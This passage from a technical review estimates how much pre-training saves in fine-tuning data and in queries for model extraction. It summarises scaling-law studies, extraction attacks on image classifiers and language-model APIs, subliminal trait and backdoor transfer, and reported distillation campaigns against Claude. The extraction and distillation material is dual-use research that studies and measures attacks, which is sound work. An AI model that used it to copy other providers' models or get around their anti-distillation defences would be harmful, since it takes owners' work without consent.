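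Effective data transferred also compares fine-tuning only with training the same network from scratch, when a different network might do better. In Li, Bonassi and colleagues' wider comparison, a network with about 500,000 parameters trained from scratch scored 0.962 on one set of heart diagnoses, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The best fine-tuned model, with 91 million parameters, scored 0.969. The gap was much wider on other tasks, such as predicting a patient's sex, where the best from-scratch score was 0.823 and the best fine-tuned score was 0.941.

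### Why the saving is not a fixed number

In the regression model, a better starting point saves the same number of examples no matter how many the builder collects. This would correspond to an α of 0 in Hernandez and colleagues' law, while an α of 1 would mean that pre-training multiplies the data by a constant. Their measured values are much closer to 0. With 100 times as much Python data, the saving grows by a factor of only 2.3 after pre-training on text, and 1.6 after pre-training on text and code.

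Pre-training may help unevenly, which could explain why the saving grows at all. English text probably teaches a model a lot about the comments and names in Python code and much less about its syntax. The regression, however, describes the starting point by a single distance, as if every weight were equally close to its goal.

Suppose that the regression has 1,000 weights and noise variance 1, as before. For half of the weights, pre-training cuts the squared distance to a hundredth of its from-scratch value. For the other half it does nothing. If the builder uses the best penalty for each half, the saving is:

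| Examples used in fine-tuning | Examples needed from scratch | Examples saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,900 | 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 19,000 | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 133,000 | 33,000 |

With few examples, nearly all the error comes from the weights that pre-training did not help, which hides the advantage of the weights it did help. As more examples correct the first group, the advantage becomes visible and the saving grows, levelling off at 49,500 examples. Nobody has tested whether this explains the Python result, but a slowly growing saving is compatible with the regression's basic logic.

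The faster rates that Shabanzadeh and colleagues proved do not apply to the Python result, because Hernandez and colleagues kept the amount of pre-training data fixed.

### When fine-tuning data is plentiful

The power law fits only while data is scarce. For each model size, Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python code a model needs to get within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. They counted data as scarce below a tenth of that amount.

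Near the full amount, pre-training began to hurt small models. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with a million parameters did better when trained from scratch. Small fine-tuned models did not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the estimated amount of training. Hernandez and colleagues call this effect ossification, on the idea that pre-training sets the weights in a way that is hard to undo with later training. In the regression, a builder who chooses the penalty well loses very little from a bad start, so better training settings might have prevented the harm. Hernandez and colleagues did not test this possibility, and they note that large models may behave differently.

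The best-known case against pre-training comes from computer vision. For years, researchers built object detectors from networks trained to classify the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained the same detectors from random weights on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places them more accurately and makes fewer false detections.

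| COCO training images | From scratch | From ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Interpolating between the from-scratch scores suggests that starting from ImageNet weights saved roughly 2,600 additional images when training on 1,000, a little under 2,000 when training on 3,500, and almost none when training on 10,000. The number of images saved must have fallen, because 2,600 more would still have added about 2 points at 10,000. These estimates probably overstate the saving, because He and colleagues chose the training settings for the pre-trained detectors. When they tuned the settings for the from-scratch detector with 1,000 images, its score rose from 3.5 to 5.4.

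"Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training" showed that a detector can perform well without ImageNet pre-training. It also showed that pre-training doesn't automatically prevent overfitting, since the pre-trained detector overfitted 35,000 images until the researchers changed its settings. Pre-training still saved a lot of data with fewer than 10,000 images, and a lot of computation with 10,000 or more. With 10,000 images, the from-scratch detector needed 220,000 training steps to match what the pre-trained one reached in 60,000.

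Training from scratch can fall short of fine-tuning even with more than 10,000 images. On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, training from scratch on 15,000 images reached 77.6, compared with 82.7 when starting from ImageNet weights, and longer training did not close the gap. He and colleagues suspect the reason is that VOC images contain fewer labelled objects (2.3 on average, compared with about 7 in COCO) and cover fewer categories (20, compared with 80). The number of records can therefore be a poor measure of how much data a builder has.

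The kind of task also mattered. ImageNet labels identify what is in an image but not where it is. The from-scratch detectors were ahead by about a point on a stricter version of the COCO score that requires more precise boxes.

### The transfer gap

More pre-training is no remedy if the pre-training data lacks what the new task needs. Barnett tried to separate the two in a law for the loss after p steps of pre-training and fine-tuning on f data points:

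L = (A · p^−α + G) · f^−β + E

The law has four terms:

- **A · p^−α** is the part that more pre-training removes.
- **G** is the transfer gap, which remains however long pre-training on the same data continues.
- **f^−β** shrinks both of these as fine-tuning data grows.
- **E** is the loss that no amount of either kind of data removes.

Barnett fitted the law to 750 fine-tuning runs. The runs started from 15 versions of a Pythia model (an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters) saved at different points in its pre-training. The fine-tuning sets were tiny, with stated sizes of 10 to 1,100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

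| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap G | Exponent β | Irreducible loss E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented encyclopedia | 2.57 | 0.123 | 0.54 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.126 | 1.37 |
| Enron company emails | 0.60 | 0.159 | 1.37 |
| Cat genome | 0.55 | 0.228 | 2.68 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.059 | 1.76 |

The encyclopedia consists of biographies from a fictional world, so no amount of ordinary text could teach a model its facts. The removable term for this dataset fell from about 1.84 after 1,000 steps of pre-training to about 0.05 after all 143,000. The gap was 2.57, so almost all the remaining reducible loss depended on fine-tuning data. With β at 0.123, halving that loss would take about 280 times as much fine-tuning data.

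The gap does not reliably measure distance, though. DNA is very unlike English, yet the cat genome has a smaller gap than the statistics textbook. Barnett attributes this to the genome having little structure for a model to learn, which shows up as a high E. The emails also have a larger gap than mathematics papers written after the pre-training data was collected, even though the emails were part of that data.

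A builder also cannot use the law to estimate how much data pre-training saves compared with training from scratch, because the fit describes the effect of more or less pre-training and breaks down when there is none. Setting p to its lowest value for the encyclopedia gives a loss above 100, even with 1,000 data points, while a model that guesses uniformly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.

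### Transfer between image datasets

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, fitted a law for image classifiers in which the contributions add up instead of multiplying:

error = E∞ + D_p^−α/λ_p + M^−β/λ_m + D_f^−γ/λ_f

D_p is the amount of pre-training data, M the size of the model and D_f the amount of fine-tuning data. E∞ is the irreducible error, and each λ sets the scale of its term. The experiments used transformers with 2.5 to 38 million parameters, pre-trained on up to about 1.2 million images and then fine-tuned on four datasets, using between 5% and 100% of the images at each stage.

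| Fine-tuning dataset | Pre-training exponent α | Fine-tuning exponent γ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 0.620 | 0.377 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.412 | 0.359 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.609 | 0.587 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.129 | 0.331 |

Halving the part of the error due to limited fine-tuning data takes about 3.3 times as many images on CIFAR-100 and about 6.3 times as many on ImageNet100. The exponents alone are not enough to support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that pre-training data matters most, because the size of each term also depends on its λ, and on CIFAR-100 the two exponents are nearly equal. The pre-training exponent of 10.129 for CIFAR-10 looks like a failed fit, since it would mean that doubling the pre-training data cuts the pre-training term about a thousandfold. ImageNet100 is a subset of ImageNet, so its images probably overlap with the pre-training data.

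Yang and colleagues did not train any models from scratch for comparison, so their law describes the value of more pre-training, as Barnett's does. The laws disagree about how that value changes as a builder collects more fine-tuning data:

| Law | Fine-tuning data saved by a better start |
|---|---|
| Regression with an even start | A fixed amount |
| Hernandez and colleagues, text to Python | A slowly growing amount, but a shrinking multiple |
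| Barnett | A fixed multiple |
| Yang and colleagues | An amount that grows without limit |

The last row follows from the addition, because more pre-training lowers the error by the same amount at every D_f. A model with less pre-training therefore eventually cannot catch up, however much fine-tuning data it gets. The detectors trained by He and colleagues did catch up, which none of the four laws predicts. Each law may describe the range its data came from, but a builder who extrapolates beyond that range is mostly relying on the law's algebraic form.

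### When pre-training goes on too long

More pre-training can also make a model a worse starting point. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compares saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion version scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Its results fell to about the level of a version pre-trained on half as much text.

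To find out why, they trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on different amounts of web text and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pre-training. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and at a fixed learning rate (the size of each training step) it did more damage after longer pre-training. Eventually this added damage outweighed the improvement in the starting model.

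A lower learning rate reduces the damage but can keep the model from learning the new task well. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each new task, very long pre-training eventually worsened results on two of six tasks. For Python code, it worsened only the model's retention of web text. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines the role of learning rates.

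This problem may not affect many surrogates. It appeared in OLMo-1B only beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, over 100 times the amount that a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of that size. It did not appear in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, though that is only about 20 times the recommended amount for their size. Springer and colleagues compared pre-trained models only with each other, so their results show that some of the benefit of pre-training can be lost, but not that training from scratch would have been better.

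### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many builders now fine-tune language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pre-trained weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension, the rank, determines how many numbers the builder trains. If a new task needs only a small change to the model, as Aghajanyan and colleagues' results suggest, LoRA should perform almost as well as training all the weights.

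O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss on unseen examples in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Raising LoRA's rank helped up to about 64 and made almost no difference after that.

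The amount of data mattered more. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cut the loss by about 20% on one task and 8% on another, and the percentages were nearly the same for models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. If those trends continued, halving the loss would take about 30 times the data on the first task and over 9,000 times on the second. When models trained repeatedly on the same 5,000 examples, the loss was lowest after about two passes and then rose. Replacing the second pass with 5,000 new examples always gave a lower loss.

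Rank may matter more for how well a model memorises its training text. In experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) found that the reduction in training loss grew as a power of the rank and shrank with the length of the text. A shadow model needs to treat members differently from non-members, so a rank high enough for good predictions may still be too low to imitate a target's memorisation.

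Larger starting models also reached lower losses with the same data. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with LoRA at a fixed rank, loss on unseen examples scaled as model size to the power −0.25, so a model ten times as large had a loss about 44% lower. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar trend, with diminishing returns. These results are closer to Hernandez and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from pre-training than to the results for heart recordings. But O'Neill and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with the same models before fine-tuning, not with models trained from scratch, so their results can't be used to calculate how many examples pre-training saved.

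## How many queries does a pre-trained start save in model extraction?

An attacker who copies a model by training on its answers has to query it for those answers, so the query budget replaces the number of examples as the measure of data needs. With image classifiers, a surrogate that started from pre-trained weights did better with 10,000 queries than one that started from random weights did with 100,000. The saving is harder to measure with language models, because a pre-trained surrogate can already do much of what researchers test it on before it is trained on any of the target's answers.

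### Image classifiers with and without ImageNet weights

Zhang, Fang and Shi (2021) give the clearest comparison of pre-trained and random starts in *Thief, Beware of What Get You There*. They reran Knockoff Nets, an attack that sends images to a target model and trains a copy on the probabilities the target returns, starting the copy first from pre-trained weights and then from random ones. Their main target was a ResNet-34, a standard image-recognition network, which sorted Caltech-256 photographs into 256 categories.

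| Target | Copy's starting weights | Images sent | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256, ResNet-34 | ImageNet | Caltech-256 | 10,000 | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-34 | Random | Caltech-256 | 10,000 | 78.4% | 20.1% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-50 | Random | Caltech-256 | 10,000 | 85.2% | 22.4% |
| Caltech-256, ResNet-50 | Random | ImageNet | 100,000 | 85.2% | 29.7% |
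| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Random | ImageNet | 100,000 | 84.5% | 18.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Random | ImageNet | 1,000,000 | 84.5% | 77.8% |

The first two rows differ only in the starting weights. With about 39 photographs per category, the copy that started from ImageNet weights came within 0.3 points of the target, while the one that started from random weights ended 58 points behind. Smaller and larger networks that started from random weights did hardly better (21.8% and 21.1%), so architecture does not explain the failure.

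Zhang and colleagues never got a from-scratch copy to 78% on Caltech-256, so this gap cannot be expressed as a number of queries. A from-scratch copy given ten times as many queries reached only 29.7%, which suggests that the pre-trained start saved more than a factor of ten. This bound is loose because those queries were ImageNet photographs, which may have been less useful for learning Caltech's categories. On the ImageNet target, a from-scratch copy reached 77.8%, but it needed a million queries, nearly as many as ImageNet has training images, so the attacker had almost repeated the original training. A hundredfold saving on Caltech-256 is therefore plausible, but it was not measured.

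Pre-training appears to help more here than it did for the object detectors of He and colleagues, where 10,000 images were enough for training from scratch to catch up. A Caltech photograph comes with only one category, so it teaches less than a COCO image, and ImageNet's labels suit the Caltech task better than they suit object detection. Training settings may also explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that Adam, a popular optimiser, always gave much worse copies than plain stochastic gradient descent, and that copies kept improving long after the point where ordinary training would overfit. Better settings might have raised the 20.1%, but hardly by 58 points.

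An attacker can do without a pre-trained start when the task is easy and the target gives detailed answers. Zhang and colleagues also copied classifiers for FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories, starting from random weights. When they sent the target only pictures of handwritten digits, the copy classified 66.7% of the clothing correctly. When they sent clothing from only two of the ten categories, the copy still recognised 68.7% of pictures from the other eight.

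This works because the target returns a probability for every category. A picture of a sandal may get a small probability of being a boot, and over thousands of pictures these small probabilities describe what the target classifies as a boot. When Zhang and colleagues also removed every picture that the target gave more than a 10% probability of belonging to a missing category, the figure fell from 68.7% to 16.9%. On Caltech-256, the from-scratch copies also received full probabilities but still performed poorly.

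### A good start or a shared start?

ImageNet weights could have helped the Caltech copy in two ways. They contain general features, such as detectors for edges, fur and wheels, which any network pre-trained on photographs would supply. The target also seems to have started from the same weights. Zhang and colleagues mainly favor this second explanation. They argue that when the target and the copy both start from models pre-trained on the same dataset, the weights give the attacker "significant prior knowledge" of the target, and extraction becomes much like ordinary fine-tuning.

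Zhang and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because that would take a third copy starting from weights that are equally good but unrelated to the target's. They cite an earlier study in which copies got worse when the target had not come from the same pre-trained model. They also cite the original Knockoff Nets experiments, where larger copies usually beat smaller ones but lost this advantage against a real black-box model. The attacker there had no reason to expect that the copy and the target shared a starting point, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is why the advantage disappeared. That is a reasonable guess, but a real service differs from a laboratory target in many other ways.

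Sharing an architecture may help a little too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, without pre-training, a copy with the target's architecture is not necessarily the best one. Yet when they queried three FashionMNIST targets with random noise, the matching architecture gave the best of the three copies every time:

| Target's architecture | Matching copy | Best non-matching copy |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 40.9% | 28.1% |
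| LeNet | 62.6% | 25.1% |
| AlexNet | 23.7% | 15.8% |

All three targets had accuracies of about 88% to 91%, so noise alone gave poor copies even of an easy classifier. Nonsense queries can produce far better copies with a shared pre-trained start. Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, assumed that the target's owner and the attacker both fine-tune a large pre-trained language model such as BERT. Their attacker sent random sequences of words, with a few adjustments for each task, and needed no real training data. With a few hundred dollars' worth of queries, the attacker made copies that performed only slightly worse than their targets on tasks including question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

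Krishna and colleagues say the attack became feasible only with the shift to transfer learning. A copy that starts from BERT has already learned to process English, which it could never learn from queries made of random words. The queries therefore only have to supply what the owner's fine-tuning added.

### Why answers to unrelated questions can be informative

Research on subliminal learning, the transfer of traits through seemingly unrelated data, helps to explain why such queries work. Cloud and colleagues, whose results *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises, had a language model biased towards a particular animal generate data, filtered out every explicit reference to the animal, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model acquired the same preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives number sequences as an example of such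 data. The effect appeared when the two models shared a base model, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights.

They also proved that, under suitable conditions, a student with the teacher's starting weights moves in the teacher's direction when it trains on the teacher's outputs. For a single small step and a squared loss, the argument is short:

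1. Teacher and student both start at the weights θ₀. Fine-tuning then moves the teacher by a small amount Δ_T.
2. On an input x, this changes the teacher's outputs by about J·Δ_T. The matrix J records how fast each output changes with each weight at θ₀.
3. The student is still at θ₀ and trains to match the teacher's outputs on x. One gradient step of size η moves it by Δ_S = η·Jᵀ·J·Δ_T.
4. The inner product of the two moves is Δ_T·Δ_S = η‖J·Δ_T‖², which is never negative.

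So the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever x is. If the teacher's change was a gradient step on some task, then to a first approximation the student's loss on that task also falls or stays level, even if x is unrelated to the task.

A student that starts from a different model has no such guarantee, because its error on x includes the difference between the two starting models. Suppose a model has two weights and outputs the weighted sum of two inputs. The teacher starts at (0, 0), and fine-tuning moves it to (0.1, 0.2), so it outputs 0.3 for the input (1, 1). A student at (0, 0) outputs 0, which is too low, so training raises both weights, as fine-tuning did for the teacher. If the student starts at (1, 0) instead, its output of 1 is too high, and training lowers both weights. In this linear model, the second student would still reach the teacher's weights after enough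 varied queries, but the first few may not move it the way fine-tuning moved the teacher.

In extraction, the target is the teacher and the surrogate is the student. If both come from the same base model, almost any answer carries some information about the target's fine-tuning. The amount depends on the query. If fine-tuning hardly changed the target's output on an input, training on that output barely changes the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a consistent finding, that the transfer of traits from teacher to student depends on a small set of "divergence tokens". These are the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens, and masking them mostly removes the effect. A large set of answers can therefore contain few useful ones.

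Researchers disagree about whether the shared start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. On this account, the teacher acts as an essentially random network that turns a bias into a shift in its outputs, and only a student with the same internal structures can map the shift back to the same bias. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied the starting weights, the order of the pre-training data, the data itself, and the models' size and architecture, and found that transfer did not require teacher and student to share any of them.

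The direct test should carry more weight than the argument, although it has two limitations. It used base language models without chat training, and one of its two settings gave the student the teacher's probabilities for each token, which most services don't provide. The result is consistent with the theorem, which shows that a shared start is sufficient but not that it is necessary. An attacker who cannot identify the target's base model can therefore still learn from the target's answers, though presumably with more queries.

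Transferring a preference for owls is also much less than producing a working copy of the target. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the usual experiments cannot even distinguish between a student that acquires the teacher's preference and one that acquires just the concept the teacher favours. Other studies it cites have transferred capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), but an extraction attacker wants everything the target's fine-tuning added, and the theorem does not give the number of queries needed for that.

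### Language models at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six extraction attacks on the same pair of language models. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and every surrogate began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller chat model from the same developer. The two models differ in size, so they cannot share starting weights and the theorem does not apply. The attacker saw only text. Most attacks trained the surrogate with LoRA and drew their questions from a common pool, of which 80% were real chat requests and the rest were questions from public datasets.

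Liu and colleagues measured accuracy as the average over six tests of science, general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness and arithmetic. They measured fidelity by comparing the surrogate's answers with the target's on 3,000 open-ended prompts, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical text and 0 is roughly the level of unrelated text. With 1,000 queries, the results were:

| Attack | What the surrogate learns from | Accuracy | Fidelity |
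|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The target's full answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Pairs in which the target's answer counts as better than the surrogate's own | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Only the answer text extracted from each response | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Full answers to template questions and follow-ups | 59.1% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Repeated comparisons between the target's answers and the surrogate's attempts | 57.4% | 0.289 |
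| GAD | A second model that learns to tell the target's answers from the surrogate's | 55.8% | 0.148 |

Simple imitation did as well as any of the more elaborate methods. Model Leeching matched the best accuracy but had the lowest fidelity, which makes sense for a surrogate that never trains on the target's full responses.

For four of the attacks, Liu and colleagues also varied the budget. Each cell gives accuracy, then fidelity:

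| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7%, 0.343 | 61.1%, 0.337 | 60.5%, 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.9%, 0.344 | 61.1%, 0.338 | 61.4%, 0.159 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7%, 0.337 | 61.1%, 0.073 | 56.3%, −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9%, 0.350 | 59.1%, 0.349 | 57.7%, 0.350 |

Using a hundred times as many queries changed accuracy by between −5.4 and +0.6 points. The small differences may well be noise, since SeqKD scored 58.3% in another of the benchmark's experiments with the same pair of models and the same 1,000-query budget, 2.8 points below the figure in the table.

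The fall in fidelity is more surprising. The target always gave its single most likely answer, so the training data contained no random noise, and in the regression such answers can only bring a copy closer. Here, SeqKD surrogates trained on ten times as many of the target's answers became much less like the target. They also became more repetitive, with the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeated earlier ones rising from 12% to 46%. This looks like a training problem rather than a limit on what 10,000 answers contain. Liu and colleagues used the same LoRA settings at every budget, and an attacker who tuned them for 10,000 queries might get a better result. Their benchmark therefore shows only that extra queries do not automatically help.

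### The score before extraction

Liu and colleagues report neither the surrogate's accuracy on the six tests before extraction nor the target's. Without those figures, an accuracy of 61% after extraction is not enough to judge whether the extraction succeeded or to calculate how much of the gap it closed.

SeqKD goes through the answers once and updates the weights after every 32 of them. With 100 queries, the surrogate gets only three or four small updates and can hardly have changed. Its accuracy of 60.7% and fidelity of 0.343 are therefore probably close to what Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct achieves without fine-tuning. If so, 10,000 queries added nothing measurable to its accuracy, and the model already had most of the "extracted" ability before training.

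The benchmark also includes experiments with a second pair, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B as the surrogate. Unlike the Llama surrogate, Qwen2.5-7B had no chat training. Three defences altered the target's answers to make them worse training material. They changed the accuracy of SeqKD and SODA surrogates by at most 1.1 points, as one would expect if these surrogates learned little even from unaltered answers.

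The other result directly compares agreement with the target before and after extraction. On 508 multiple-choice questions, the untouched Qwen2.5-7B chose the same option as the target 27.8% of the time. After 1,000 queries, the figure was 25.2% with SeqKD and 25.4% with SODA, a drop of about a dozen questions. With QEDKS it was 46.7%, so extraction can have a large effect on a surrogate with more left to learn. QEDKS also used four times as many updates as SeqKD and ten times the learning rate, which may explain its success better than its choice of questions does. But the developer's own chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, without any of this training, agreed with the target 70.5% of the time. An attacker who started from that model would have had higher agreement before sending any queries than any of the three methods reached after 1,000.

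Training on a thousand poor answers can still make a surrogate worse, evidently undoing some of the benefit of its pre-trained start. With the Llama pair, Liu and colleagues translated the target's answers into French and back before training on them, which lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points compared with training on the untranslated answers.

Judging an extracted model properly takes several comparisons:

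| Compare the extracted model with | The difference measures |
|---|---|
| The starting model before extraction | What training on the answers added |
| The same start, trained on the same questions with answers from another source | What this target's answers added |
| A copy trained on the same answers from random weights | What pre-training added |
| A copy that began from unrelated weights of similar quality | What sharing the target's start added |

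Zhang and colleagues made the third comparison. For their classifier, the first is trivial, because an ImageNet network has no outputs for Caltech's 256 categories until someone trains them, so it would start at chance, about 0.4% accuracy. The target itself gives a rough version of the second, since it was trained from ImageNet weights on true Caltech labels. It scored 78.4%, and the copy scored 78.1%. The target's answers were therefore about as useful as true labels, and an attacker who already had labelled photographs would have had little reason to steal the model.

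For language models, the third comparison hardly needs an experiment. The longest answer in Liu and colleagues' benchmark was 1,536 tokens, so 10,000 answers contain at most 15 million tokens. A common rule of thumb for pre-training recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, or 160 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. An attacker who started from random weights would need over 100 million answers of maximum length to collect that much text. By this crude count, a pre-trained start saves on the order of 100 million queries, nearly all of which would otherwise be needed to teach the copy to use language.

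### Sixteen million exchanges

Campaigns against commercial language models have used far larger budgets than any of these experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to extract the abilities of its Claude models, with over 16 million exchanges between them. Anthropic attributes them to three AI laboratories:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
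|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers against a rubric; alternative answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with tools; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent; using and coordinating tools |

Sixteen million queries is 16,000 times the benchmark's standard budget. That number comes from a different project than the 10,000 queries that did not improve a Llama surrogate, so the two don't conflict.

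Liu and colleagues tested a small surrogate on short questions, many of them multiple-choice, that it could largely answer already, so in the regression's terms it started near its goal. The campaigns targeted what Anthropic calls Claude's most differentiated capabilities, meaning the things that other models did less well. The laboratories wanted abilities that their own pre-training had not supplied, where a model can learn more from each answer.

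An exchange is also a smaller unit than a training example. A model working as an agent reads a file, runs a program, looks at the error and tries again, and each step can be an exchange. If a typical coding task took 50 exchanges, 13 million would cover 260,000 tasks, which does not seem excessive when spread over many programming languages, tools and kinds of problem. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many.

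Some queries to a stronger model don't produce examples for the student to imitate. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* distinguishes transferring a specific skill from using a stronger model as a "data engine" for all of post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into a finished product. A data engine can write answers, pick the better of two answers, or check the student's work during reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's grading requests were of this last kind. A grader must check every attempt the student makes, so the number of queries grows with the length of training rather than the size of a dataset.

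Diminishing returns also push up the number of queries. If the trends O'Neill and colleagues found on two commercial tasks held from 1,000 examples to 16 million, which is doubtful, the loss would halve nearly three times on one task and only once on the other. A company competing at the frontier may find that worth paying for, but someone who wants a cheap chatbot would not.

The campaigns' results are much less clear than their size. Anthropic reports the number of exchanges but not the students' scores before and after training on them, so its account has the same gap as the benchmark. Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in an issue brief that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its builder obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. The starting model also matters. Interconnects adds that distillation is often one stage in a long process,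 which makes it hard to isolate any one teacher's contribution.

### What an answer contains

Query counts don't show how much information each answer contains. The Caltech copy received 256 probabilities for each photograph, while the Llama surrogates received only text. When a language model reasons before it answers, the reasoning may be the most valuable part of its output, but developers often hide it or shorten it to a summary. When DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of taking such reasoning from OpenAI's models, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

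OpenAI has since compared student models trained on a teacher's exact reasoning with others trained on high-level summaries. The students learned coding and defensive security work. After fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning, those trained on the exact reasoning did better. O’Shei (2026) summarises this result, from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

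The exact steps show a student model how to find a faulty function, which it would have to infer from a summary such as "found the faulty function and fixed it". These steps are also longer, so part of their advantage may come from having more text to train on. An attacker who sees only summaries needs more queries to get the same result, if that is possible from summaries at all.

Developers can also limit the number of answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. A cut of that size would leave between 130,000 and 1.3 million of the largest campaign's 13 million exchanges, still more than Liu and colleagues' largest budget.

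In the regression, noise-free answers reduce the squared distance to the target in proportion to their number, which gives an idea of which attackers a defence would hurt most. If an attacker has enough queries to remove half of the squared distance and a defence blocks 90% of them, the attacker removes only 5%. A surrogate that began at a squared distance of 1 then ends at 0.95 instead of 0.5, and one that began at 0.1 ends at 0.095 instead of 0.05. The first attacker loses ten times as much accuracy as the second in absolute terms, and both end with a model little better than the one they started with.

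## How closely must a surrogate match its target?

How closely a surrogate must match its target depends on its purpose. A working copy only has to be good at the target's task. A surrogate for membership inference has to score members and non-members much as the target would, which is harder to achieve and check. The usual measure of similarity, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, is a poor guide to whether a surrogate suits either purpose.

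### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate three goals for someone copying a classifier:

- Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct label.
- Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same output as the target, right or wrong.
- Functional equivalence means that the two give the same output on every possible input.

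If the target makes mistakes, a surrogate cannot be both fully faithful to it and fully accurate, because a faithful copy repeats those mistakes.

A surrogate's measured fidelity to its target depends on which inputs the builder tests and on what counts as the same output. Jagielski and colleagues count two outputs as the same if they share the most probable label, so a target that gives a label 99% probability and a surrogate that gives it 55% match perfectly.

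A surrogate can be functionally equivalent to its target without having identical weights, but achieving this is infeasible in general. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that output zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs. If that fraction depends on three features with 256 possible values each, it is one in 16.8 million, and finding it can take about that many queries. Checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, so there is no efficient general method even for someone who has both sets of weights. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) therefore measures approximate equivalence, which allows small differences in output and exempts a tiny fraction of inputs, such as one in a billion.

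### How much agreement is coincidence?

Suppose two models sort images into ten classes and each is 90% accurate. If they never err on the same image, they agree on 80% of images. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on 100%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images and both are wrong on 1%. There are nine possible wrong labels for each image, so they give the same wrong label in about a ninth of those cases, which brings their agreement to 81.1%. A surrogate that agrees with its target on 81% of images may therefore have learned how to do the task but nothing else about the target.

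The standard correction subtracts the agreement expected from independent errors:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

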